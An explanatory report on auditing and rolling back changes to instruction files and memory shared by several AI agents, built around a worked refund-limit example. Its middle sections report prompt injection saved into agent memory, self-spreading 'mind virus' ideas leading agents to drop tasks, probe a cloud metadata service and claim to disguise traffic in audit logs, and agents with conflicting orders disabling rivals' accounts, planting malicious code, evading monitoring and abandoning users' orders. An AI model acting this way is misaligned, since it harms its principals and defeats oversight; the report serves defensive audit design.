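# Audit records and rollback for AI agents that share instructions

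## Shared instructions and the questions an audit must answer

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools, so that it can read, write and act over many steps. Organisations increasingly run several agents that take directions from the same text, such as a file of project rules or a common store of notes. Often the agents can also edit that text, so one bad edit can alter the behaviour of agents that had no part in it. Some of the results, such as a payment or a sent message, may be impossible to undo by the time anybody checks. Auditing such a system means reconstructing how the text came to change and what followed. Rollback means returning the text, an agent or the whole system to an earlier good state.

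### How text reaches a model

A language model on its own only turns text into text. The rest of an agent is ordinary software, which engineers call the harness. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans, the harness turns the model's output into an action, and the harness then turns the outcome back into text for the model. The report uses "scaffold" for the software that connects the model to particular tools and services. The distinction between harness and scaffold matters little to an auditor, because both are conventional programs that can keep a log whatever the model does.

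The model receives only the prompt that the harness assembles, so it has no direct view of a disk or a database. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt is a list of items, each with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority). Codex first adds a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask a person before running a command. It then adds "user instructions" gathered from several sources, with the more specific ones later, followed by a note on the working directory and finally the user's message. If the model requests a tool call, such as a command that prints a file, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the list and sends the whole list to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. The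 stored sequence of prompts, tool calls and results from one run is the agent's transcript.

A company's refund rules and a web page the agent just fetched end up in the same list. Each item's role indicates how much weight the model should give it, but this is only guidance, so text from the web page can still influence what the model does next.

The list also holds copies of files, so an agent that loaded a file at nine o'clock keeps working from that version even if somebody edits the file at ten. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the list grows past a threshold during a long session, Codex replaces it with a shorter one, a step Bolin calls compaction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness re-reads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction. A session can therefore begin under one version of the rules and finish under another without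 being restarted.

This gives plain text some of the power of code. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Northeastern University, describes agents that the lab runs on OpenClaw, an open-source platform. Markdown files hold each agent's identity, memory and working rules, and the agent can edit any of them, with "no compilation step, no schema, no deploy". When a programmer changes the source code of a conventional refund program, a careful company tests, reviews and releases the change before it affects customers. Saving one new sentence can be enough to change what a refund agent does, because the next agent to load the file will follow it.

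A computer executes the code it is given, but a model may not follow every line of its instructions. Anthropic describes the contents of these files as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that when two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. For rules that must hold, it recommends settings and hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points regardless of what the model does. An investigator who shows that an agent loaded an instruction has therefore not shown that the agent acted because of it.

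### The kinds of shared instructions and who can write them

Shared instructions are any text that several agents load as guidance and that at least one of them can edit. The most familiar kind is the project file, a markdown document in a code repository. OpenAI (2025) describes its AGENTS.md as a simple, open format for project-specific instructions, and contributed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025) reported that more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted it about four months after its release. CLAUDE.md is the equivalent for Claude Code, which can also read AGENTS.md. *Agent READMEs* (2025) covers 2,303 such files from 1,925 repositories and three coding tools (Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot). All three tools load the files at the start of a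 session and keep them in context.

Claude Code's instruction files come in layers, and different people can change each one. An organisation's administrators can install a file on every machine, and individual developers cannot selectively exclude it. A project file is kept under version control in the repository, so in practice anyone who can commit can change it. A personal file belongs to one user. Claude will also edit a CLAUDE.md when a user asks it to. Any of these files can import others, to a depth of four hops, so an edit to an imported document changes the agents' instructions while the main file stays the same.

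A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of task, stored in a file named SKILL.md. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a design in which the agent's prompt starts with only the name and description of each installed skill, and the agent reads the full text if the model judges the skill relevant. An agent may therefore have a bad skill installed for months without ever reading it. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the platform's guide to its file layout, a skill in an agent's own workspace takes precedence over managed and bundled skills of the same name, so anyone who can write to the workspace can override those skills.

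OpenClaw also popularised nothing so much as the odd habit of giving an agent a file about its character.

It is unclear how far that habit has spread. SOUL.md sets out persona, tone and boundaries, and OpenClaw loads it in every session. The user can edit it from a control panel, and the agent can edit it with its file tools. In an installation with several agents, each normally has its own workspace, so an edit to a persona file mainly affects later sessions of the same agent.

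Common memory is the loosest kind of shared instruction, because agents write to it as part of their ordinary work. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores that many sessions can attach at once, where each session can see what the others write. Sessions get read and write access by default, but the developer can make access read-only. Every change creates an immutable version, which includes the session responsible if an agent made the change.

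GitHub instead ties writing to a person's permissions. Its Copilot Memory serves a coding agent, a code reviewer and a command-line tool. Copilot records a fact about a repository only in response to actions by a user with write access, but anyone who uses Copilot Memory in that repository can then benefit from it. Each fact cites the code that supports it, and Copilot checks those citations against the current branch before using the fact. Unused facts disappear after 28 days. Facts can come from a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that closed without merging, but the citation check should catch them if the code does not support them. The check would be less useful for a statement of company policy, because there is no code to check it against.

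### Permission and the five questions

An unauthorised change is an edit to shared instructions that has not been permitted by any person or rule with the authority to do so. With so many possible writers, the definition should not depend on guessing their motives. It covers a sentence planted by an attacker, and also an edit by a well-meaning agent that deletes a rule it thought was a duplicate. It does not cover a foolish edit by the manager who owns the policy, however much harm the edit does.

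Technical access does not make a change authorised either, because an account may be able to write to every line of a file while its holder has permission to change only some of them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, treats trust as specific to a purpose. An outside tool may be trusted to report the weather but not to write a lasting instruction, and a collaborator who can edit shared notes may still lack permission to expand what another user allowed. Permission must trace back to a principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. This definition gives clear answers only where somebody has decided who may change what. A company that never decided who owns its refund limit will struggle to say whether an edit to the limit was authorised.

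An audit of a suspect change has five questions to answer:

1. What changed?
2. Who or what changed it?
3. On what authority?
4. Who relied on it?
5. What did they then do?

Version-control software keeps every committed version of a file along with the account that committed it. This history shows what changed and helps identify who changed it, but it doesn't record who reads the file, so it cannot show who relied on an edit. Claude Code has an optional hook that logs which instruction files loaded, when and why. Anthropic offers it as a debugging aid, but an auditor would want something like it running all the time.

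### A worked example

Suppose four agents, A to D, work for one company and share an instruction file and a memory. Version 41 of the file requires human approval for refunds over $50.

| Time | Who | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Agent C | Loads version 41 |
| 10:04 | Agent B | Having read a supplier's web page, writes version 42, which raises the limit to $500 |
| 10:10 | Agent A | Loads version 42, and pays refunds of $120, $200 and $310 |
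| 10:30 | Human editor | Adds new opening hours (version 43) |
| 10:40 | Agent D | Loads version 43 |
| 10:45 | Agent D | Writes memory note M1, "refunds up to $500 are automatic" |
| 10:50 | Agent C | Reads M1 and pays $90 |
| 11:00 | Staff | Notice the change |

Agents A and B use the same repository account, so the file's history lists that account as the author of version 42 and doesn't show which agent wrote it.

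Under version 41, all four payments, $720 in total, would have needed a person's approval. The supplier's page cannot replace that approval, because a supplier has no authority over another company's refund limit, though it may be a good authority on its own goods. The edit lacked permission whether the page contained a planted instruction or B misapplied something innocent that it read there.

Version 43 mixes good and bad content. The human editor was authorized to post new hours and left the refund line alone, so the $500 limit now sits in a version with a trusted person's name on it. Saving a file does not mean approving every sentence in it, but an auditor who looked only at the latest version could easily assume that the editor had approved the limit.

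Agent C is the hardest case. It never loaded version 42 or version 43, so a search for agents that read the altered file would miss it. At 10:50 its context held both the correct rule from 09:00 and M1, which contradicts that rule, and the payment it made is consistent with M1. B had changed a threshold in a file that people could inspect and compare with earlier versions, but D stated the result as a fact in M1 without recording its source.

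### Why recording and reversing depend on each other

Restoring version 41 at 11:00 would throw away the new opening hours and leave M1 in place for the next agent to read. A better repair requires knowing that M1 came from version 43, that the refund line in version 43 came from version 42, and that C read M1 before it paid. Provenance is the recorded origin of a piece of content, and lineage is the chain of reads, copies and summaries that connects such pieces. An auditor follows the chain backwards from the $90 payment to B's edit, while the person doing the rollback follows it forwards from B's edit to everything that needs repair. Ding and colleagues conclude that without stored provenance there is no lineage to audit, "which is why audit and rollback co-fail". A careless rollback can also undermine the audit, because overwriting version 42 destroys the evidence of what changed.

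Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 88 touch on audit and only 27 offer any rollback mechanism. The figure of 27 overstates the work on the cases that matter most here, because it combines reverting a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished task and undoing an outside effect such as a payment, which the survey considers rarer still. These counts show only what researchers have worked on. The claim that audit and rollback fail together rests on an argument about how one operation feeds the other, not on trials of running systems. The argument is persuasive in the refund example. If the record omits the fact that D loaded version 43 before writing M1, nothing else in it connects the $90 payment to agent B or gives anyone a reason to delete the note.

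## How unauthorised changes get in and spread

The $500 refund limit entered the company's shared text twice, first in agent B's edit to the instruction file and then in agent D's memory note. These were different kinds of mistake, and an auditor would look for evidence of each in a different place.

Unauthorised changes reach shared instructions by four main routes. An agent may treat outside text as an order, or decide to make an edit that nobody asked for. It may also obey one principal whose orders conflict with another's, or summarise something and leave out the limits on its use. In every case, the file's own history may show only a new line, a time and an account name.

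### Outside text taken as an order

Attackers plant instructions in web pages, documents and emails, hoping that an agent will read and obey them. This is called prompt injection. It can work because the text of a fetched page goes into the same prompt as the company's rules. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a web agent that read one manipulated product page and saved the planted instructions to its memory. The agent later recalled them on other websites, where they bypassed its permission checks.

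Such a case is hard to investigate because the session where the misbehaviour occurs may never have opened the page. Its transcript then shows only a memory that loaded normally. The fetch and the write are in an earlier transcript, and the page's owner may have changed the page since. If the harness kept that earlier transcript, it clearly shows the call that fetched the page, the page's text, and then the write. The file's history holds only the write, so for version 42 it would show the new limit and the account that A and B share, but would not mention a supplier.

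Testing a new note before saving it gives limited protection. A coding agent can check that the note leads to working code, but Shah and Kathrotia point out that passing this test does not show that the note came from a trusted source.

### Ideas that pass between agents

A message from another agent is also outside text, because an agent cannot pass on a permission that its principal never gave. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead any agent adopting them to pass them on. Six agents worked on one simulated coding project for 30 turns each. They took tasks from a common queue, worked in the same files, and could message one another and write notes to a memory file. One of the six started with instructions to spread an idea and had no tool except messaging, so it could not write the idea into a file itself. In one layout, this agent could message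 all five others. In a harder layout, it could reach only one agent, which could then reach the rest.

The researchers tried two fairly harmless ideas (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two harmful ones (that a particular country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate people). At the end of a run, they warned each agent that it was about to lose its context and gave it one more turn to write in its memory file. A separate language model scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, which meant the file clearly advocated the idea, counted as adoption. The researchers also considered judging whole transcripts and questioning the agents afterwards, but found those measures noisy.

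Adoption depended heavily on the model. When the seeded agent could reach everyone, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. The harmless ideas spread more widely, except that DeepSeek did not write the AI welfare idea to memory, apparently because it lacked the skill rather than because it resisted the idea. Adoption was low in the harder layout, where the idea usually did not get past the go-between.

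Some agents changed what they did as well as what they wrote. Gemini agents that adopted the idea of AI supremacy dropped their coding tasks, and some edited a start-up script so that the idea would persist. More serious actions were rare, and an agent sent commands to the cloud host's internal metadata service in only one trial in 20. One agent wrote in its final notes that its network traffic was now listed in the audit logs as routine maintenance. The notes are full of science-fiction bravado, and the claim may well be false. Auditors therefore have good reason not to treat a memory file as a record of what an agent did.

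A further experiment more closely resembled how instruction files carry behaviour between sessions. Pairs of agents met briefly and then lost their context, keeping only their files. These included a persona file, like OpenClaw's SOUL.md, which the harness loaded into the prompt every time. When an idea told agents to carry out some action, agents that had written it into their persona file passed it on in 55% of attempts. The rate was 17% for agents that had stored it in another file, mostly because they never brought it up. Files that load automatically therefore need the closest monitoring.

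Ideas also changed as they passed between agents. An idea about American dominance became, after several agents, a remark about the type of computer system the agents ran on. The researchers found that such diluted versions could spread just as well as the originals. A search for the original wording would miss them, so an auditor needs to know what each agent read.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to the persona file, stopped the spread almost completely, even when the researchers looked for ideas that could get past it. This result comes from the paired encounters, not the six-agent coding team. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. Their evidence that the risk is limited is fairly good. On a mock social network they got no lasting spread without help from conventional malware, and they found no sign of very successful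 spread on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents. However, most of the models they tested now have successors, and more capable models were not reliably more resistant. In the paired encounters, GPT-5.4 was about as easy to persuade as Haiku 4.5.

In a case like this, the transcripts contain the messages that spread the idea. The history of the memory files would show only that several agents had each written notes, which would look like separate decisions.

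Agents can also go wrong together without exchanging messages. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* distinguishes spread between agents from spread through a shared environment, where one feature of a common codebase or website affects every agent that encounters it. Agent A got the $500 limit from the environment, because it loaded a file and received no message from B. Both kinds of spread may happen at once. In the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an OpenAI agent justified continuing by pointing to its peers.

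Matching edits do not prove that one agent copied another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a run in which 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of code the same name. They ran on the same model and had started at the same time. An auditor who finds the same bad sentence in two files still needs a record of a read or a message that connects them.

### Edits that nobody asked for

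An agent with write access can change the shared rules without being asked. For instance, it might take what it learned from one awkward task and make it a rule for every other agent.

Unauthorised edits can be well meant. In the paired encounters that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found instructions in its persona file to spread an idea. It refused to follow them, deleted them and warned the other agent. Agents that carried the warning often persuaded their partners to clean up their files too. Most companies would be glad of this, but no person had approved the edits, so they are still unauthorised unless a company has a rule that lets agents remove suspect text. They can also destroy evidence, because an agent that cleans its file deletes a copy of the text that an investigator needs.

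Writing "do not edit this rule" in the file is weak protection. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of rule files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness, so they worked only if the model followed them.

An unprompted edit appears in the transcript as a write with no earlier request for it from a person. An auditor can conclude that no one made a request only if the transcript is complete, including everything from before any compaction. A file history cannot show that a request was missing, because it does not record requests. It may include a commit message, a short note explaining the change, but in this case the agent under investigation wrote the note.

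### Orders that conflict

Sometimes the orders cause the trouble, even though every agent is doing what its principal asked. Anthropic tested this in a setting inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model each received an order to convert a Python program on a shared server into another programming language, and each order named a different language. At first, no agent knew the others existed. The researchers watched the agents for four hours and ran the test 120 times with each model.

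The agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's version so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone.

Some newer models were much better at stopping. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

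Anthropic reports little about what the agents told their users. In many of the truces, the agents explained the conflict in commit messages or notes, apologised for their behaviour and asked for a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their users' orders under terms the agents had negotiated among themselves. According to the headline of VentureBeat's *Three Claude agents given conflicting orders sabotaged each other*, the agents did not tell users what they had done, but Anthropic does not report this.

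A history of the program's code would show versions in different languages replacing one another. It would omit the three orders that explain the conflict, and the locked accounts, because locking them didn't change the code. Because of the disguises, it might also point to the wrong agent. Each agent's transcript contains its own order, so an auditor has to compare all three to see the conflict. The truces make this harder because the agents cleaned up their malicious code as part of them.

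These agents were in conflict over a program, but the same conflict can arise over a shared file of rules. Suppose a finance manager tells one agent to hold the refund limit at $50 while a sales manager tells another to raise it. Each agent's edit then follows a manager's instruction, and the auditor has to find out which manager has authority over the limit.

Milder conflicts occur in everyday tasks. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulated settings in which several users' agents shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. The agents sometimes overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, though this varied considerably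 between models and settings. If an agent saved such a claim to shared memory, for example that the finance manager was happy with a higher limit, later readers could easily mistake it for a real approval.

### Summaries that lose their source

Agents summarise text to shorten their prompts, which is called compaction, and to turn experience into memory. Shah and Kathrotia report that on one set of tests, compaction kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. In a separate coding test, replacing old tool output with placeholders worked as well as summarising it, which suggests that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes the damage. If a summary omits "ask before changing the refund limit", the agent may change the limit without asking while following all the instructions it still has. Compaction does not edit any shared file, so a file history does not show when the constraint disappeared.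 An auditor can find this only by comparing the full transcript with the summary that replaced it.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loss, which it calls authority collapse. A memory keeps a claim but loses the source-based limits on how an agent may use it. For example, an agent has grounds to update a user's profile if the user says that they live in Seattle, but not if a third party says so. Yet both statements may be stored as "The user lives in Seattle".

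Formally, a source with authority label ℓ permits a set of uses Π(ℓ), and a stored memory m implies a set of uses Π̂(m) by how it presents the claim. The memory overstates its authority when Π̂(m) ⊈ Π(ℓ), meaning it implies at least one use the source did not permit. The claim may be true and contain no instruction, so a filter for falsehoods or planted commands would let it through.

To measure this, the researchers built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but the user stated it directly in one, while in the other it came from a source such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion. The researchers tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems, on each of seven models. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination avoided it only because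 it stored none of the claims that lacked the user's authority.

The 48 are combinations in which collapse happened at least once, so the figure does not mean that nearly every memory was wrong. On average, 17.8% of the claims that lacked the user's authority became memories that overstated their authority. Agents stored another 8.2% with their limits intact and did not store the rest. About two-thirds of the stored claims had therefore lost their limits.

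Zhan and colleagues also tested whether the loss affects what agents do. They gave agents a memory and a task that depended on it, and counted how often the agents took the action the memory suggested.

| What the agent received | Acted when the source did not permit it | Acted correctly when the source did permit it |
|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
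| The bare claim and a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The bare claim and the strictest label that any source in the conversation implied | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The bare claim and the correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source described, and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With only the bare claim, agents acted about half the time, whether or not the source allowed it. The general warning and the strictest label made agents act less often overall, which blocked legitimate actions as well as unauthorised ones. The correct label marked each memory as "authorised", "attested" (a trusted source vouches for it, but the user has not decided anything) or "unendorsed", and this let agents distinguish legitimate actions from unauthorised ones. Such a label still depends on the model to follow it. Most of the remaining failures came from GPT-5.4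 mini, which acted without permission in 33.1% of cases even when the bare claim carried the correct label.

In a complete pipeline, where one model wrote the memories and acted on them and another predicted the labels, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero without harming legitimate work. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one pipeline, and the researchers had chosen the acting model because it respected labels well in earlier tests.

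In the refund example, note M1 is a case of authority collapse because nothing in it showed agent C that nobody had approved the limit. D found the limit in the company's own instruction file, so a labelling rule that used only information from D's session would probably have marked it "authorised". M1 would have carried the right label only if B had attached one to version 42 when it took the limit from the supplier's page, and every later copy had kept that label.

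If the memory store keeps versions, its history shows that D created M1 at 10:45, but there is no earlier version to compare it with. An auditor has to compare the file D loaded with the note D wrote, both of which are in D's transcript, because M1 on its own reads like an ordinary statement of company policy.

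## What each audit record must contain

Most of what an audit record must contain follows from the five audit questions. The record must include the text before and after the edit to show what changed. It must identify the agent as well as the account, and include the outside text the agent was working from, to show who or what made the change. It must point to an approval or a rule that somebody can look up to show authority for the change. Auditors also need a record of every later read to find who relied on the edit, and a link from each reader's actions to the text that was in the prompt at the time to find what those readers did.

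An audit record is a structured entry with fields like these. The harness writes it, because a model's own account of what it read or why it acted can be wrong.

### What a log of prompts and tool calls leaves out

Ordinary agent logs list the prompts sent to the model and the tool calls it returned. Shah and Kathrotia argue that critical failures happen between those entries, when the harness moves text among four places: the working context (the prompt), the session history (the full transcript kept outside the prompt), the environment (whatever the agent acts on, such as files and web pages), and persistent memory (which outlasts the run). A move can let in unchecked text or lose information when the text is rewritten. A rollback is also such a move, and it may restore only part of the earlier state.

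For example, agent D's harness loaded version 43 of the instruction file before the model did anything, so the load was not a tool call. A log of D's tool calls would start with D writing note M1, and D would appear to have made up the $500 limit. A log that also kept D's prompt would include the refund line somewhere in a long block of text, possibly without identifying the file and version it came from.

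Missing approvals can also cause false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic checker for rules that span several steps. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times. The checker caught most attack chains, but it also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs because the logs didn't show that somebody had approved the action.

### A record at every transfer

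Shah and Kathrotia propose putting a wrapper, a small piece of ordinary code, around each of eight kinds of transfer. The wrapper writes a record and runs its checks before the harness makes the change. The model itself does not need to be modified. Many of the record's fields are hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from a text and that change if even one character of the text changes.

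| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records | Checks that need no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result or web page enters the prompt | Source, hash, labels for trust and sensitivity, and the tool call that produced it | Carrying the labels forward |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rule files, tool descriptions and memories | A hash of each, which rules have a matching control, and why each memory got in | Comparing hashes, and applying the admission policy to stored labels |
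| Compaction | The harness shortens the prompt | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full transcript | Matching identifiers before and after |
| Memory write | An agent saves something for later runs | Writer, source passages and their labels, an authority label, and the result of any test | Checking the source, and running a test if there is one |
| Consolidation | The harness merges or rewrites memories | Source entries, authority label, whether the entry is still valid, and which entries it replaced | Following lineage and revocations |
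| Action | The agent changes something outside the prompt | Tool, arguments, inputs and labels, permission, approval, times used, and time of day | Applying policy and permission rules |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Which snapshots it restored, the matching state on the model's server, and effects already committed | Matching identifiers |
| Delegation | One agent gives another a task | Task, inputs, labels and permissions passed on, and the result that came back | Checking that the second agent has no permission the first one lacked |

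Most of these checks are simple comparisons. Comparing strings cannot show whether a summary has kept a user's rule in different words, so that check needs a model. Predicting how much authority a new memory should carry also needs a model. Checking whether the memory is true is harder still. A coding agent can often run a test, but web and office tasks rarely have one, and Shah and Kathrotia leave that problem open.

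Checks that use a model are slower, and an attacker can target them because the checking model reads the same outside text as the agent. For compaction, the harness can reduce the risk by extracting the user's rules from the user's own messages before any outside text arrives. After compaction, a model checks which of those rules the summary still contains, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if any of the user's rules are missing. The harness keeps the checking model's prompt and answer for an auditor to review.

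Trust labels are useful only if the harness preserves them when it rewrites messages, but a cautious scheme can label too much as untrusted. Suppose the harness summarises twenty messages, one of them a web page, and gives the summary the lowest trust label among them. The whole summary, including the manager's instructions, is then untrusted because of one page. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately, tracking the source of each claim, or replacing old tool results with placeholders instead of summarising them.

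The harness must also base each label on its own record of where the text came from, regardless of any source named in the text. In the replay study, one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that requested it prevented this. A supplier's page presented as finance department policy would still get a supplier's label, because the harness records the address it fetched.

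Shared instruction files fit this scheme a little awkwardly. B's edit at 10:04 counts as an action because the file sits in the agents' workspace, while D's note M1 counts as a memory write. But an edit to shared instructions needs both the approvals in the action record and the authority labels in the memory record, because every agent that later reads the new line will treat it much as it would treat a memory. Neither record's list of fields includes the text before the edit, although the common format has room for file snapshots. A company that adopted the design would need to make snapshots compulsory for instruction files.

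### Six groups of fields

All eight transfers use one record format, which Shah and Kathrotia divide into six groups of fields:

1. When and where it happened: the kind of transfer, the step, the session, the harness's own clock time, and a hash of the previous record, which helps to expose later tampering.
2. Who acted and by what right: the component that acted, the responsible principal, the permission in force, any approval, and how many times an agent has used that approval.
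3. What went in: an identifier, hash and labels for each piece of text.
4. What came out: the same details for the result, with pointers to full copies.
5. What the harness checked: each check and its result, whether it used a model, and the user constraints then in force.
6. For actions and rollbacks, which saved copies of the files, transcript and memory belong together, and which state on the model's server goes with them.

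The second group includes a count of how many times each approval was used because an agent that crashes and resumes, or retries a failed step, can act on the same approval again. If a manager approved one refund of $120 and the agent paid it twice, a record that showed only the approval would make both payments look proper.

The sixth group is needed because the server that runs a model may save time by keeping intermediate calculations from earlier text. After a rollback, the server may still hold calculations from text that the harness has removed. Some commercial services hide these calculations, so the harness can record only that it could not see them.

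The third and fourth groups are the most useful in an investigation, because one record's output is another record's input. An auditor can follow these links from the $90 payment back through M1 to the supplier's page. Shah and Kathrotia trace a similar chain in which a web page caused two problems. It planted an instruction in memory, and it was so long that it triggered compaction, which dropped one of the user's constraints. Neither problem raised an error, but the transfer records would expose both.

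### Reads

For shared instructions, reads matter as much as writes, though they are easy to leave out of a log because they change nothing. Each read record must identify the agent and the version it loaded. Otherwise, nobody can tell which agents a change reached.

Version 42 was current from 10:04 until 10:30. Agents A and C were both working during that time, and both later turned out to have paid refunds over $50 without approval. An auditor with only the file's history and the payments could not distinguish the two cases. The read records show that A loaded version 42 at 10:10, while C had loaded version 41 at 09:00 and read nothing more about refunds until M1 at 10:50, so the two agents need different repairs.

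Read records can also show that an instruction did not affect an agent. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a general standard for describing where data came from, defines usage as the moment an activity begins to use something, and notes that the thing could not have affected the activity before then. If C had stopped work at 10:45, its read records would show that it never read the $500 limit. This works only if the harness logs every read. A missing entry does more harm here than elsewhere because an auditor will take it as proof that the agent never saw the text.

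The harness should record the text that entered the prompt, not just the file's name. Each imported file needs its own entry. A skill needs one entry when its short description loads and another if the agent opens the full text. If the harness reloads a file after compaction, it should record a new read, because the file may have changed. An agent can also run a command that prints part of an instruction file. The harness would log the output as an observation, but the output's hash would not match any complete version of the file, so the record should also include the file's path and version number.

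Shah and Kathrotia recommend that companies adding these records to an existing harness step by step start with actions and approvals, and only then label what enters the prompt. That order makes sense for an agent working alone but is doubtful for agents that share instructions, because a company that stopped after the first step would have a good record of A's three payments but no record that version 42 was in A's prompt.

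An agent can read an instruction without relying on it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, therefore distinguishes between using a piece of text and depending on it. A log can show directly that a step used the text, but people have to infer whether the step depended on it, for example by running the step again without it. An auditor can therefore use read records to list the agents that could have relied on version 42, but needs further work to establish which of them did.

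### The record for version 42

A full record of B's edit might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Edit to the shared instruction file at 10:04, with session and step numbers |
| Writer | Agent B, through the account it shares with agent A |
| Principal | The company |
| Text before | Version 41: refunds over $50 need human approval |
| Text after | Version 42: refunds over $500 need human approval |
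| Version read | B had version 41 in its prompt |
| Source | Inputs include a supplier's web page (address, hash and the call that fetched it), labelled as outside text with no authority over company policy |
| Authority | Permission to write to the repository; approval for a change of policy: none |
| Checks | Refund rule changed without approval: failed |
| Full copies | Pointers to both versions, the page and B's transcript |

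The source field lists the supplier's page as an input, not as the cause, because the harness can log everything in B's prompt but can't determine which item led B to write the new line. The check that failed doesn't require a model, so the harness could have run it before saving the file and blocked version 42.

Now suppose the harness left one field out of every record it wrote.

Without the text before the edit, an auditor would see a limit of $500 but could not tell that the edit had raised it from $50. Version control would keep the earlier text of the instruction file, but a memory store that overwrites its entries would lose it, and whoever repaired the store would have nothing to restore.

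If a record omits the version the agent read, the auditor can't distinguish A from C and so can't answer the fourth question. For B, the auditor also can't tell whether the agent read version 41 and changed a rule it could see, or worked from an older copy and may have overwritten the rule without reading it.

If the record leaves out authority, readers can't answer the third question, though the gap is less obvious. B's edit at 10:04 and the human editor's at 10:30 would both look like changes by accounts with permission to write. A blank field could mean either that nobody approved the edit or that nobody recorded the approval, so the harness should write "none" when it looks for an approval and finds nothing.

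If the record omitted the source, the company could only partly answer the second question. The record would still identify B, which the repository cannot do, but nobody would have a reason to check the supplier's page. The company might correct the file and shift its suspicion to B, and another agent could read the same page the next morning and make the same edit.

The answer to the fifth question depends on the payment records, each of which must list what was in the agent's prompt. If C's record did not, the $90 payment would look like an isolated mistake by an agent that had loaded the correct rule.

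### What other schemas lack

Few companies will design a record from nothing, so it helps to know what existing lists of fields cover. Wang and colleagues give a checklist for agents with memory and for groups of agents. W3C's PROV standard is older and covers any kind of data. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for tracing software, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* applies it to AI agents. A span is a timed record of one operation. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* documents the audit log of Agent Mesh, a commercial product for running agents.

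| Schema | Text before the edit | Version read | Authority | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey checklist | The previous version | Memories retrieved, and who used them | Only a general "policy context" | Yes |
| PROV | A link to the earlier version, without its text | Yes | Whom the writer acted for, but not whether anyone approved | A link, with no trust label |
| OpenTelemetry | No field | Memories found by a search; instructions only if switched on | No field | At most an identifier for a data source, with no trust label |
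| Agent Mesh | No field | No field | Whether the user's permissions allowed the tool | No field |

The authority column has the weakest coverage. Wang and colleagues considered adding a relation that links an action to the policy that permitted it, but left it out because the works they surveyed express permission only indirectly, and they treat the question as open. The closest relation in PROV is delegation, which shows on whose behalf someone acted. B works for the company, so the edit could be carelessly recorded as done on the company's behalf even though nobody there had approved it. PROV allows extra fields, so a company could add one for approvals. The survey's checklist also has no entry for compaction, so a log built from it alone could fail to show when an agent lost a rule.

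OpenTelemetry's conventions are instead meant for diagnosing problems like the one that opens its *Inside the LLM Call*, in which an agent took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The fields cover the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model and the amount of text processed. System instructions and messages are opt-in, so by default a span for agent A at 10:10 would show which model ran and for how long, but not the rules it had loaded. The agent's version number would help only if the company changed it with every edit to the instruction file, which would be an easy partial remedy.

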